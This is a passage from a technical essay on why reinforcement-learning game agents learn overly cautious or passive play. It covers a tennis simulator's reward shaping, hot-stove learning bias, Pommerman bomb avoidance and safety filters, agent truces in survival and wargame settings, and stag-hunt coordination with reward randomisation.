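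Players' beliefs about good strategy can also differ from what they do. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026) asked eight college players to mark the best spots to aim their serves. The players mostly chose spots too close to the lines for their accuracy, but their actual serves centred on safer spots, closer to the calculated optimum.

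### What the shaped reward favours

The agent maximises its reward rather than its chance of winning the point, and the two favour different strokes. The next table shows what each rally stroke earns if the agent repeats it until the point ends. The sums include the basic rewards, the two adjustments for aggressive strokes and, where stated, the 0.05 for continuing. They leave out discounting, the situational bonuses and the bonus for long rallies. These sums, too, are not Mohan's.

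| Rally stroke | Reward per point, without the 0.05 | Reward per point, with the 0.05 | Reward per step, with the 0.05 | Share of the agent's rally strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.055 | 60–63% |
| Aggressive groundstroke | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.139 | 29–32% |
| Neutral groundstroke | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.062 | 6–8% |
| Approach to the net | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.047 | 0.3–1% |

Without the reward for continuing, the aggressive stroke earns by far the most reward per point because of its bonus. Adding the extra 0.05 puts the lob first, because a rally of lobs lasts about nine strokes and a rally of aggressive strokes about three. The ranking then matches how often the agent uses each stroke. The neutral stroke wins the most points but ranks third because it gets no bonus and its rallies are shorter than the lob's.

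The 0.05 alone doesn't explain the lobbing, because a match contains many points and a long rally delays all the rewards that come after it. Per step, the aggressive stroke earns about two and a half times as much as the lob. This matters because matches against this opponent average 550 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 37% of its value.

We estimate that the delay outweighs the lob's single-point advantage once the discounted reward from the rest of the match exceeds about 0.4, or about 2 with the long-rally bonus. The agent collects roughly 0.15 per step on average, so the rest of the match is worth more than 2 until about the last dozen steps. An agent that maximised this reward accurately should therefore attack in most rallies, but Mohan's agent doesn't.

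The reward for continuing may still have influenced training, for instance if the agent learned the value of the current point more accurately than the value of later ones. The paper is inconsistent about this part of the reward. When describing problems during development, Mohan mentions adding penalties for each step but doesn't give their size. Such penalties would make lobbing even less attractive, so the reward would be a weaker explanation for it.

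### Did a heavy penalty cause the caution?

Mohan's own explanation begins with an earlier version of the reward, in which the penalty for losing a point was 5 instead of 1. Agents trained on it blocked 87% of the time and avoided aggressive play. Mohan concluded that the penalty had taught them to avoid risk in a way that guaranteed losses.

The penalty can't have had that effect within a single point, because every point ends in a win or a loss. When the reward for a loss is −5, a blocked return is worth −1.59 and an aggressive one −1.71, so blocking is still the better choice.

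The penalty does give each new point a negative expected reward, because an agent would need to win five points in six to break even and the best serve in the table wins only about two in three. The agent therefore gains by putting off the next point. Leaving out the other rewards, an agent that rallies with lobs loses 0.19 per step, compared with 0.26 for neutral strokes and 0.59 for aggressive ones. Discounting also makes later losses count for less. The simulator stops a match after 750 steps and names the player who is ahead as the winner, so the agent takes no loss on points it has not had time to play.

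Some agents did behave like this. Mohan reports that matches often reached the 750-step limit while the agent played what Mohan calls endless defensive loops. Mohan blames weak penalties for long rallies and doesn't connect these matches to the −5 penalty, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

Mohan cut the penalty for a loss to 1 and added bonuses for aggressive play, and reports that the agent's choices then became balanced. Yet the final agent blocks about 94% of returns, more than the 87% that prompted the change. If the penalty had been the main reason for blocking, the share should have fallen, though the comparison is not clean because Mohan also rewrote the simulator during development. A simpler explanation, based on the table, is that blocking wins slightly more points than the alternatives.

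In discussing the final agent, Mohan still says that the reward function penalizes lost points heavily and rewards won points only moderately. The stated reward does the reverse, since a lost point never subtracts more than 1 and a won point always adds at least 1, often more.

### An opponent that never adapts

Mohan also points out that the opponent has no memory. A human player who knew the return would almost always be a block could move forward and attack it. In the simulator, the hundredth block has the same chances as the first, apart from the modifiers, so the agent has no reason to vary its play.

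The fixed opponent explains why the agent is predictable better than why it is defensive. The same opponent lets the agent hit the same risky serve about nine times in ten. If aggressive returns had won the most points, the agent could have hit those every time. During evaluation, the agent always picks the stroke with the highest estimated value, however small the lead, so a 94% share of blocks doesn't show that blocking has a much higher estimated value than the alternatives.

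A fixed opponent makes results look better than they should. Chan and colleagues calculated a player's best shots against an opponent who keeps to an average pattern of play. In one cross-court rally, a player with worse than average accuracy had a 42% chance of winning the point with ordinary shot selection and about 89% with the calculated shots. They thought such figures were too optimistic, partly because the calculation exploited small sampling errors in the simulated data and ignored how hard the incoming ball was to play.

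An agent trained only to win rallies needn't become defensive. Ding (2026), in *ShuttleArena*, trained simulated badminton agents against a pool of their own past versions and a few scripted opponents, and rewarded them only for winning the rally. These agents played shorter rallies than professionals do, placed more shots near the sidelines and hit fewer defensive lifts from the net. But Ding's simulator differs from Mohan's in nearly every other respect, including flight physics, player movement and the ability to aim without human error. Ding names exact execution and simplified movement among the likely reasons for the short rallies, so the result can't show that changing opponents alone would stop Mohan's agent from playing defensively.

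### Steady rewards and small differences

Mohan also suggests that the network learns the value of safe strokes more easily because their results vary less. Learning can favour low-variance actions in this way, but the effect wasn't strong enough to determine the agent's choice of serve. The agent learned to prefer the wide flat serve even though it settles the point at once 55% of the time, compared with 36% for the kick serve.

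However, the flat serve has a fairly large advantage over the kick, at 3.3 percentage points. The blocked and neutral returns are almost exactly equal, so even a slight bias in the estimates could decide between them. Such a bias might also help explain why the agent chose lobs over neutral strokes, even though neutral strokes win 1.7 more points per hundred rallies. Mohan analyses the play of one final agent and doesn't test this explanation separately. Training several agents from different random starting points would show whether they all settle on the same strokes. If some blocked and others played neutral returns with equal success, the 94% would be mostly due to chance in training.

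### The agent that lobbed and lost

Mohan also describes an earlier agent, trained with a simpler version of the same learning method, that lobbed even more. Lobs made up 75.5% of all its decisions, or about 84% of its rally strokes. Against an opponent of skill 0.50, it won 1 match in 100.

Mohan reports that the failed agent used blocked returns 2.4% of the time and the successful one 95.2%. But the first figure is a share of all decisions, while the second is a share of returns only. The failed agent blocked about 53% of its returns, so the two agents differed less than Mohan's comparison suggests.

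Lobbing can't explain the failed agent's results if the published table applied to its matches, because an agent that only lobbed would win more than half its rallies. The failed agent made about 51 serves and returns per match, so it played about 51 points. A player who loses a best-of-three match without winning a point plays 48, so if these were full best-of-three matches, the agent must have lost almost every point.

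The table is equally hard to reconcile with Mohan's report that agents trained against skill 0.50 from the start levelled off at a 15% win rate. By the table's probabilities, even random strokes should win nearly every match. Either these agents played in an earlier version of the simulator, or the code included something important that the table omits. The sums above therefore describe the published probabilities, but they fit the successful agent well. Given its reported mix of strokes, it should win about 66% of points on serve and 54% on return, and Mohan measured 65.0% and 52.6%.

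## When learning never discovers attack

Even when the reward favours attacking, an agent may give it up before learning how good it is or could become.

### Giving up after bad luck

Suppose an attack gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, while waiting always gives 0. The average reward for attacking is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. A simple learner keeps attacking until the running total of its rewards falls below zero, then only waits.

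Let r be the probability that the total ever falls from 0 to −1. With probability 0.4, the first attack fails and the learner gives up at once. With probability 0.6, the first attack succeeds and the total rises to +1. The total must then fall by one twice to reach −1, and each fall has the same probability r because the odds never change. So

r = 0.4 + 0.6r².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The correct one is 2/3, because a total that rises by 0.2 per attack on average has some chance of never falling below zero. Two learners in three therefore abandon the better action. Two in five learners abandon it after one attack, and almost half within three.

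A learner that has wrongly stopped attacking can't discover its mistake, because waiting always earns 0 and reveals nothing about attacking. The opposite mistake corrects itself, since a learner that overrates attacking keeps attacking and sees the losses. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell describes this asymmetry in general terms and proves that a bias remains even if the learner keeps sampling the worse-looking option, but less often.

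A more patient learner runs less risk. If it gives up only when its total reaches −5, it does so with probability (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. But it loses more when attacking really is bad. If the odds were reversed, both learners would eventually stop, the first after 5 attacks on average and the patient one after 25, with five times the loss.

Exploration also helps a learner return to attacking. Suppose the learner that gave up attacking when its total fell to −1 still makes exploratory attacks on 5% of steps, and attacks freely again once its total is back to zero. Getting back to zero takes five exploratory attacks on average, or about 100 steps.

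### The hot stove effect

This bias is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then never sits on any stove lid again, even a cold one. James March's *Learning to Be Risk Averse* (1996) used simulations to show that learners can come to avoid risk, or to seek it, just because they stop trying options that turned out badly. Denrell and March's *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) argued that such learning is biased against new options as well as risky ones. Both biases discourage attacking, which is risky and which beginners do badly. Denrell and March also found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, but it also keeps learners longer with options that really are poor.

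A better learning rule doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that even a risk-neutral learner with an optimal learning policy may come to prefer a sure reward to a gamble with the same average and a symmetric spread of outcomes. If the gamble usually brings a small gain and occasionally a large loss, the learner may instead come to seek risk, because its early experience tends to be good.

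Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, proved a similar result for ε-greedy. Their learner estimates each action's value by averaging all its past rewards, and its exploration rate falls towards zero slowly enough that it never stops exploring. Suppose a safe action with a fixed reward ties for the best average reward with risky actions whose rewards have symmetric, continuous distributions. The probability that the learner picks the safe action then approaches 1, again because underestimates last longer than overestimates.

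If attacking is strictly better, this learner eventually finds that out, but it may take a very long time. In their simulations, Haupt and Narayanan set the exploration rate at step t to 1/t. At that rate, a learner with two actions makes only about 14 exploratory choices in its first million steps, and about half of those are attacks. They proved that one remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus to the estimate of any action the learner has seldom tried.

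But continued exploration isn't always enough. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias in risky decision making* (Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm, 2022) describes a learner that chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a risky one that averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1. After each choice, the learner moves its estimate for that option a fixed fraction α of the way towards the reward it received. A higher β makes it favour the option with the higher estimate more strongly, but it always tries both options sometimes. It still ends up choosing the worse, safe option more often whenever α(β + 1) is above 2. With α = 0.5 this happens at every β above 3, and with α = 0.1 only above 19. When α is large, the estimate depends mostly on the last few results, so earlier good results soon have little effect. Methods that train only on recent games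 may have a similar weakness.

The evidence from people is mixed. In Toyokawa and colleagues' experiments, people whose choices implied a larger α(β + 1) took fewer worthwhile risks. But in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert found that the typical participant did not become risk-averse when the payoffs changed over time.

A learner can also stop exploring even if it has never suffered a loss. *APEX* (2026) describes a language-model agent, Reflexion, that carries lessons from one attempt to the next. In a small maze, it settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the reward of 80, which an agent without memory sometimes reached.

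In all the mathematical results above, an attack's odds of success stay the same however often the learner tries it. In most real games, the odds improve with practice, so an agent that stops attacking loses the chance both to get better at it and to learn its value.

### Pommerman: bombs that kill their owners

The best-documented example is Pommerman, a 2018 research version of the video game Bomberman. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board full of walls, some of them wooden. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, stay still or place a bomb. A bomb explodes ten steps later and kills any agent in its flames, including the one that placed it. Bombs are also the only way to clear the wooden walls that separate the agents. In the team version, two agents play against two, and the game is a draw if both teams still have a survivor after 800 steps.

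Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) reported that two standard learning algorithms failed to play well against SimpleAgent, the built-in opponent in the game Pommerman, unless they had very large batches of data and a shaped reward. One reason was that placing bombs correlated strongly with losing, although no agent can win reliably without them. RBC Borealis, a research lab that entered the 2018 competition, observed that agents which kill themselves while exploring can learn never to place a bomb, and called the resulting play cowardly.

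Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how likely an untrained agent is to die from its own bomb, assuming it places one bomb and then moves at random until the bomb explodes. On a typical starting board, the agent dies 38–46% of the time, depending on which corner it starts in. In the best case, the middle of an empty board, it dies 16% of the time. In the worst case, a long corridor, only one of the 5⁹ (about two million) sequences of moves leads to safety.

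An agent may need about eight bombs to reach an opponent. At a 40% risk of dying per bomb, it survives all eight only 1.7% of the time. Suppose the opponent is harmless, surviving the eight bombs is enough to win, and the rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for dying and 0 for a draw. The expected reward for bombing is then about −0.97, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If practice halves the risk to 20%, the expected reward is still −0.66. It rises above 0 only when the risk falls below about 8%, and reaches +0.70 at a risk of 2%. Until an agent becomes much better at surviving its bombs, it therefore gets more reward by giving them up.

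More random exploration can make this worse. An agent that knows the way out of the corridor, but picks one of its five available moves at random 10% of the time, makes all nine correct moves in only 47% of attempts. At that success rate, bombing is a bad choice, though it would be a good one if the agent stopped moving randomly. In the earlier example with fixed odds, by contrast, random attacks were part of the solution.

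### Winning by doing nothing

Opponents also kill themselves with their own bombs, which rewards agents that just stay out of the way. If an opponent places three bombs and each has a 40% chance of killing it, it dies 78% of the time even if the agent never attacks. The agent then receives the full reward for winning, whatever it was doing. RBC Borealis calls such games false positives and warns that they can reinforce hiding.

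*Solving Pommerman with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes a later attempt to build on the lab's work, reports that agents facing an opponent that moved at random learned faster on larger boards. This surprised the experimenters. Recordings showed that the agents were retreating to a corner and waiting for the opponent to kill itself, a strategy that was safer on a larger board.

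RBC Borealis's agents found a more skilful way to win without placing bombs. When SimpleAgent placed a bomb and tried to step away, the agent moved towards the same square at the same time. The rules sent both back to their previous squares, and the agent repeated this until the bomb killed SimpleAgent. The tactic works very well against SimpleAgent, but it leaves the agent with no attack to use against other opponents.

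### Filtering out fatal moves

Gao, Kartal and colleagues addressed this with a filter that removes moves leading to certain death. For each move, the filter calculates how many steps the agent would need afterward to get out of reach of every bomb. If a bomb would explode first, the agent can't choose that move. The calculation isn't perfect, because it treats bombs as stationary and unseen parts of the board as walls.

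They tested the filter against opponents that never moved, so the agent only had to clear a path, place a bomb beside them and escape. Without the filter, the agent's success rate was still zero after five days and 400,000 games, but the same algorithm learned the task when the filter was added. The resulting agents also won about 70% of team games against SimpleAgent, although they had trained only against the stationary opponents.

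This is good evidence that exploration was the problem. The filter only removes moves, so the unfiltered agent could have followed the filtered agent's better policy. The simulated robot that never pressed its button likewise had a better policy available.

Some timidity remained even with the filter. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes the lab's competition entry, which used a similar filter and came second among the learning agents. During training, it won around 70% of games against stationary opponents, but its win rate stayed below 20% against opponents that moved carefully and placed no bombs. Nearly all the other games were draws.

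*Solving Pommerman* reports that Skynet agents usually drew against each other, probably because the filter made them too cautious. The agents also stopped placing bombs after a teammate died. The paper attributes this to the way teammates shared rewards, but the researchers couldn't fix it. The engagement threshold is another possible reason. A win earned +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a lone survivor should attack only if it has a better than even chance of winning, which it may well not have against two opponents. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

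### Shorter fights, demonstrations and easier opponents

Another remedy is to start training games close to combat. In the example above, an agent that starts beside its opponent needs one bomb instead of eight. At a 40% risk it wins 60% of the time, so attacking is worth +0.2 even to a beginner. The designer can move the starting positions further apart as the agent improves. The Generals.io training also used a curriculum of starting distances. A method called Backplay starts training near the end of a recorded game and works back towards the beginning, which requires a simulator that can start from any position.

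Demonstrations can show the agent how to survive its own attacks. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*, trained agents for a two-player version of Pommerman on a smaller board. They ran 24 copies of the game in parallel, and in one of them a search program chose moves by simulating random continuations. The agent's network learned both to win and to imitate the program's moves. This agent learned faster than one trained without demonstrations, and against SimpleAgent it also learned a better policy. The search program didn't have to be an expert player, as long as it avoided obvious deaths. Simulating 75 continuations per move helped more than simulating 150, probably because the program ran faster and provided more examples.

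Designers can also begin with easier opponents. In *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024) started with stationary opponents, then added moving ones, and finally ones that placed bombs at random. The agent moved to the next stage once it won 55% of its games. At first it was rewarded only for exploring, so it wasn't penalised for killing itself, and the exploration reward faded as it began to kill opponents. After further training by self-play, it beat Skynet in 96% of games. It won 30% against one agent that searches ahead, and under 9% against five others that search ahead or communicate with their teammates. Huynh and colleagues didn't train an agent without the easy opponents, so the result doesn't show how much those opponents helped.

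*School of hard knocks* (Shelke, Meisheri and Khadilkar, 2021) did make such a comparison. All its agents first learned to imitate SimpleAgent and then played 100,000 training games, but each agent faced the opponents in a different order. The table shows the percentage of games that some of these agents won after training.

| Training after imitation | Stationary opponent | SimpleAgent with a filter | The same, without bombs | Previously trained agent |
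|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| All opponents almost from the start | 94.0 | 61.6 | 46.4 | 68.2 |
| 20,000 games against the stationary opponent first | 95.8 | 64.0 | 52.6 | 66.0 |
| 60,000 games against the stationary opponent first | 95.8 | 42.4 | 30.4 | 46.4 |
| Harder opponents added gradually | 91.2 | 63.4 | 52.0 | 70.0 |

Training briefly against the stationary opponent made little difference, and training against it for long hurt performance, at least when it used up most of a fixed training budget. But these agents had already learned the basics of bombing by imitation, so the results don't show that an untrained agent could skip the easy opponents. Shelke and colleagues cite earlier work in which training directly against a difficult opponent produced agents that fled from danger.

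### When a few failures make everything look dangerous

A neural network may also apply what it learns from a failure too widely. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. A standard agent came to expect low returns everywhere, even on squares far from the water, and spent its episodes stepping back and forth near the start. When the experimenters kept the rewards and penalties the same but gave the agent one extra input, the distance to the nearest water, it learned which squares were dangerous, explored the rest and found the best policy.

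Designers usually can't supply such a perfect measure of danger, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how many steps away a failure is. They added this estimate to the agent's input in four simulated tasks, including driving and handling a pen. Agents given the estimate learned faster and failed less often during training than agents using the same algorithms without it. Gao, Kartal and colleagues' filter also relies on the distance to safety, but it forbids moves instead of leaving the choice to the agent.

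*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar failure in a maze with a short, risky path and a longer path within the safety limit. A risk-averse agent should take the long path, but a standard one took neither, apparently because it overestimated how unsafe the long path was. Another risk-averse agent, which explored more optimistically, learned to take it. The optimism corrected the mistaken estimate without making the final policy reckless.

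### Safe training and timid agents

Some designers may want an agent to be cautious while it learns. A simulated bomber can die 400,000 times with little consequence, but a real boxing robot may break when it falls. Research on safe exploration aims to limit such failures both during and after training.

That aim is compatible with a final policy that attacks. A designer can count failures during training and separately test whether the finished agent attacks when it has a good opportunity. The Pommerman filter prevented many deaths and still produced agents that used bombs. Avoiding failures conflicts with learning to attack when the agent can learn about attacking only by failing at it. If every failure does serious harm, giving up early may be the right decision, even if it sometimes means abandoning a good attack. Simulators and demonstrations help because they let the agent get the same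 information with less harm.

A safeguard used in training can also hide weaknesses in what the agent has learned. *SafeExplorer* (2026) studies simulated robots with a recovery policy, a separate controller that takes over when the robot is about to fall. On one four-legged robot, Go1, the paper's method kept more of its reward than rival methods did when the experimenters switched recovery off, but it still did worse than with recovery on. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suggested removing Skynet's filter once the agent had learned basic skills. Testing an agent with and without its safeguard would show whether it is ready to act without one.

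They also built an opponent called CautiousAgent, a version of SimpleAgent that places a bomb only when the bomb is certain to kill. This makes it careful but not passive. Skynet won about 70% of its games against SimpleAgent but only around 10% against a team of CautiousAgents, which finished seventh in a competition with 25 entrants.

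## When both sides settle on not fighting

An agent that has learned to attack may stop attacking if its opponent is learning at the same time. If both hold back and neither would earn more by attacking alone, their truce is an equilibrium, and further training gives neither agent an incentive to break it. Such a truce can benefit both sides only if the reward is no longer zero-sum.

### Why a truce can pay both sides

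Suppose agents A and B can have one fight that settles the match. A wins it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Both prefer to decline when p is below A's engagement threshold and 1 − p is below B's. Both conditions can hold only if the two thresholds add up to more than 1.

In a zero-sum game, the two agents' thresholds for fighting add up to 1. If A receives w for a win, l for a loss and d for no decision, then B receives −l for a win, −w for a loss and −d for no decision. A's threshold is (d − l)/(w − l) and B's is (w − d)/(w − l). One agent therefore has a higher expected reward from fighting, unless p, A's probability of winning a fight, equals A's threshold, in which case both agents expect the same reward whether or not they fight.

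Suppose that each agent receives +1 for a win, −5 for a loss and 0 for no decision. Both thresholds are 5/6, so both agents decline to fight whenever A's chance of winning is between 1/6 and 5/6. An even fight has an expected return of 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 for each agent, so each gains 2 by not fighting. Both agents could not gain this way in a zero-sum game, where the two returns always add up to 0.

Rewards for damage can have the same effect. *FightLadder* (2024), a set of fighting games for testing learning algorithms, offers a reward that combines the damage an agent deals, the damage it takes and a bonus or penalty for the result. Users can change the weights to make agents more or less aggressive. If each agent gains a for every point of damage it deals and loses b for every point it takes, each point of damage changes the pair's total reward by a − b. When b is larger, each hit lowers that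 total, and both agents can gain by staying apart. They can both gain by hitting each other when a is larger, which may look aggressive even if neither is trying to win.

A truce can be unstable even when both sides gain from it. Suppose a win gives a reward of +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and attacking reduces the attacker's reward by 0.1. If both attack and the fight is even, each averages −0.1, so both would do better if they waited and drew. But if an attack on a waiting opponent wins 70% of the time and loses otherwise, it averages 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3, so each agent does better by breaking the truce.

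### Draws that persist in zero-sum games

Zero-sum games can still end in repeated draws. The calculation above assumed that A's chance of winning is the same whoever starts the fight. If either agent would win only 40% of the time when it attacks, an attack is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and both should wait. Neither is passive, because a more active policy would not do better against that opponent.

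Training can also get stuck in draws that aren't an equilibrium. If every game returns 0, the results don't show which moves were better. *GameSmith* (2026) raises this concern about self-play and illustrates it with tic-tac-toe. A winning attack may exist, but two agents that never try it won't learn that it works.

The agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) drew some games it could have won against people. It kept moving a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten a weaker piece. Stratego is a board game with hidden pieces, and a game ends in a draw if too much time passes without an attack. The researchers restricted the pointless threats and altered the agent's input during play so that the draw seemed closer than it was.

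Self-play on the win/loss reward alone can also make an agent attack too much. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that the developers of an earlier Generals.io agent found it became overly aggressive and easy to exploit without reward shaping. Their shaped agent won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped one.

### The survival arena: when winning ends the rewards

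*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, an older, small-scale study by Andrea Fanti, shows how a reward that looks competitive can encourage agents not to fight. Fanti trained agents to survive in a walled room, where they could hit each other with a short weapon and pick up items that restored health. A circular safe zone shrank until it vanished, and agents outside it steadily lost health, so none could survive forever.

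Fanti tried three reward schemes, which the table lists with the results for matches between two agents.

| Scheme | Per step alive | Per step dead | Kill | Death | Episode ends when | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low competition | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both are dead | Attack an opponent within range, but don't seek one out |
| Medium competition | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | one is left | Avoid hurting each other |
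| High competition | +1 | −1 | +100 | −100 | one is left | Inconsistent, with few kills |

The agents killed each other most often under the low-competition scheme, though still less than once per episode. The reason may be how episodes end. Under that scheme, an agent that kills its opponent keeps collecting +1 per step with no risk of being attacked. Under the medium scheme, the kill ends the episode, so the winner collects +1 for the last step and then nothing. Two more safe steps are worth 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 at Fanti's discount factor of 0.99, so an agent should prefer them to a kill even if it is certain to win.

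It is more surprising that +100 for a kill and −100 for a death didn't restore combat. In the step that settles a fight, the winner receives 100 + 1 = 101 and the loser −100 − 1 = −101. A hundred safe steps are worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01 ≈ 63.4.

Suppose the agents can either fight now or wait 100 steps and then have an even fight, which is worth 0 on average. Fighting now is better only if an agent's chance of winning is above (63.4 + 101)/202, or about 81%. Counting only the rewards of ±100 gives 82%. Two equal agents each have a much lower chance than that, so both should wait.

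Larger rewards and penalties wouldn't solve the problem if they stayed symmetric. With +1,000 for a kill and −1,000 for a death, the threshold falls to about 53%, which is still above the 50% chance of winning an even fight. Fanti also concluded that surviving could be worth more than the reward for an early kill, and suggested either raising that reward or removing it and relying on indirect competition.

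The truce should break down near the end. If neither agent attacks, the vanishing safe zone eventually kills one of them. That agent receives −101, while the survivor gets +1 but no reward for a kill, so the two average −50. If they fought an even fight just before that death, they would average 0. Fanti thought that more training on the last phase might lead the peaceful agents of the medium scheme to fight over the remaining space.

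The low number of kills under the high-competition scheme is weaker evidence of a deliberate truce. Those agents often wandered out of the safe zone or ignored health items in plain view, so they hadn't mastered the basics of survival. In some episodes one agent killed the other early, and in others they never interacted. Fanti trained each variant for 10 million steps, far fewer than comparable studies used.

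Teams of two, by contrast, attacked opponents who came within range but spread out around the room, apparently to avoid being killed. Fanti suggests that agents tolerated the loss of a teammate because the pair shared its rewards. Another possible reason is that the first kill in a team match doesn't end the episode, so the attackers keep collecting their survival reward.

### MiniHedgemony: a wargame that ran out of time

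*MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project by Wang and Soatto, found a similar pattern in a strategy game while exploring whether changing the reward would produce different strategic styles. The report's footer is dated 2025, but the project appears to date from spring 2026, when its mentor, Tian Gao (*cs224r final projects*), was a teaching assistant for the course (*CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

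The game is a simplified version of Hedgemony, which the research organisation RAND developed to help defence planners decide how to spend limited resources under uncertainty. In each of 20 turns, an attacking side and a defending side choose their actions at the same time. Each side has its own objectives and sees only part of the situation, summarised in 23 numbers. Wang and Soatto gave the agents' networks a memory because an agent can't tell from a single observation what its opponent is planning.

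Each side first trained for 150 million steps against a rule-based opponent, to keep two untrained agents from reinforcing each other's bad habits. The agents then entered a league, a form of self-play with a pool of saved policies for each side. The sides took turns training. The side in training played against opponents drawn from the other side's pool and added copies of itself to its own pool at regular intervals.

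Wang and Soatto compared the game's native rewards with two variants. The loss-averse variant penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and the action-cost variant penalised unnecessary or expensive actions. They kept the rules and starting conditions the same and changed the training method as little as possible.

Under the native rewards, later policies consistently beat earlier ones. The attackers' Elo rating rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defenders' from around 1,000 to nearly 2,000. Once training was stable, the attackers gained about 140 points per 100 million steps and the defenders about 77. Wang and Soatto suggest that defence is harder to learn because defenders have to prepare for many possible attacks. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because the report describes a run of roughly 50 generations but fits these trends from generation 140 onwards.

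Under the other two rewards, more games reached the time limit and the agents became passive or indecisive. In several failed runs, both sides learned to preserve their scores instead of competing. Wang and Soatto argue that the original game already rewards patience and hedging, so the extra terms rewarded caution a second time.

We would expect this from the two sides' combined rewards under a truce. If one side's loss is roughly the other's gain under the native rewards, an extra penalty for bad outcomes lowers the combined reward whenever either side has a bad outcome. A penalty on actions lowers it each time an agent incurs that penalty. Difficulty in learning to attack can't be the whole explanation, because attackers improved quickly under the native rewards. The league didn't prevent passivity, perhaps because its pools can also fill with passive policies.

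But the project doesn't establish that the passive policies were an equilibrium. Wang and Soatto planned to compare playing styles only between rewards under which later policies reliably beat earlier ones. The loss-averse and action-cost runs failed that test, which shows that training went wrong under those rewards, not that the rewards lead to a stable cautious strategy. Wang and Soatto also say that the variants suppressed exploration, which could have produced the same behaviour without an equilibrium.

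A further experiment could separate these explanations by freezing one passive side's policy and training a new opponent against it, with the same reward and plenty of exploration. If the new opponent earned more reward by attacking, the truce was a failure of learning. If it also learned to wait, the reward itself was probably supporting the truce.

### When an attack needs a partner

Agents can also settle on inaction even when attacking would benefit them all, because the attack works only if they make it together. Suppose two agents can each hunt or stay safe. Each gets +4 if both hunt. An agent that hunts alone gets −2, and one that stays safe gets +1 whatever the other does.

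There are two equilibria: both agents hunt, or both stay safe. If both are hunting, an agent that stopped would drop from 4 to 1, and if both are staying safe, an agent that hunted alone would drop from 1 to −2. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting has an expected reward of 4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2, which is more than the 1 from staying safe only if q is above 1/2. If hunting alone gives −10 instead of −2, the expected reward is 14q − 10, and q must be above 11/14, or about 79%.

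Game theorists call an equilibrium in such a game risk-dominant if its action is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. With a penalty of 2, the two actions are equally good. With a penalty of 10, staying safe is risk-dominant, even though hunting together gives four times the reward.

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studied how often learning reaches the better equilibrium. In its main example, an agent that hunts alone gets a reward of −10, and one that stays safe while its partner hunts gets 3 instead of 1. Hunting is then worthwhile only if q, the probability that the partner hunts, is above 11/12, or about 92%.

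Suppose each agent starts with a random probability of hunting between 0 and 1, and gradually shifts towards whichever action brings more reward. If both start below 11/12, each gets more reward by hunting less. This makes hunting even less rewarding for the other, and both end up staying safe. The probability that both start below 11/12 is (11/12)², or 84%, so at most 16% of pairs learn to hunt together. Tang and colleagues proved this limit in general form. If the penalty for hunting alone is 100, the limit is about 2%. In their experiments with penalties from 5 to 100, agents rarely learned to hunt together, and did so less often as the penalty rose.

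### Reward randomisation

Their remedy is to train pairs of agents in many copies of the game, each with randomly changed rewards. In some copies, hunting together is easy to learn. They then test all the pairs under the original rewards, keep the best one and, if necessary, train it further in the original game.

Tang and colleagues proved that for hunting games like the one above, N such copies produce the joint hunt with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N, so ten copies succeed at least 99.4% of the time. Ten fresh starts under the original rewards would succeed at most 82% of the time when the penalty for hunting alone is 10, and at most 18% when it is 100.

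The method also worked in Monster-Hunt, a game on a 5 × 5 grid. Two agents get +5 each if they meet a monster together, but an agent that meets it alone gets −2. They can also eat apples for +2. Agents trained with randomised rewards learned to meet up and then approach the monster side by side. They earned considerably more reward than agents trained with six other methods, including some designed to encourage exploration.

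In the online game Agar.io, attacks led agents to avoid each other. Each player controls cells that grow by eating smaller ones, including the other player's. Two agents can catch prey more easily by surrounding it, but the larger one may eat its partner. Under ordinary training, the agents began to hunt together occasionally. Then one ate the other by accident and received a large reward. Both became more aggressive, and they ended up keeping apart and hunting alone. The best average reward without reward randomisation was 3.8, compared with 4.3 when it was used with further training.

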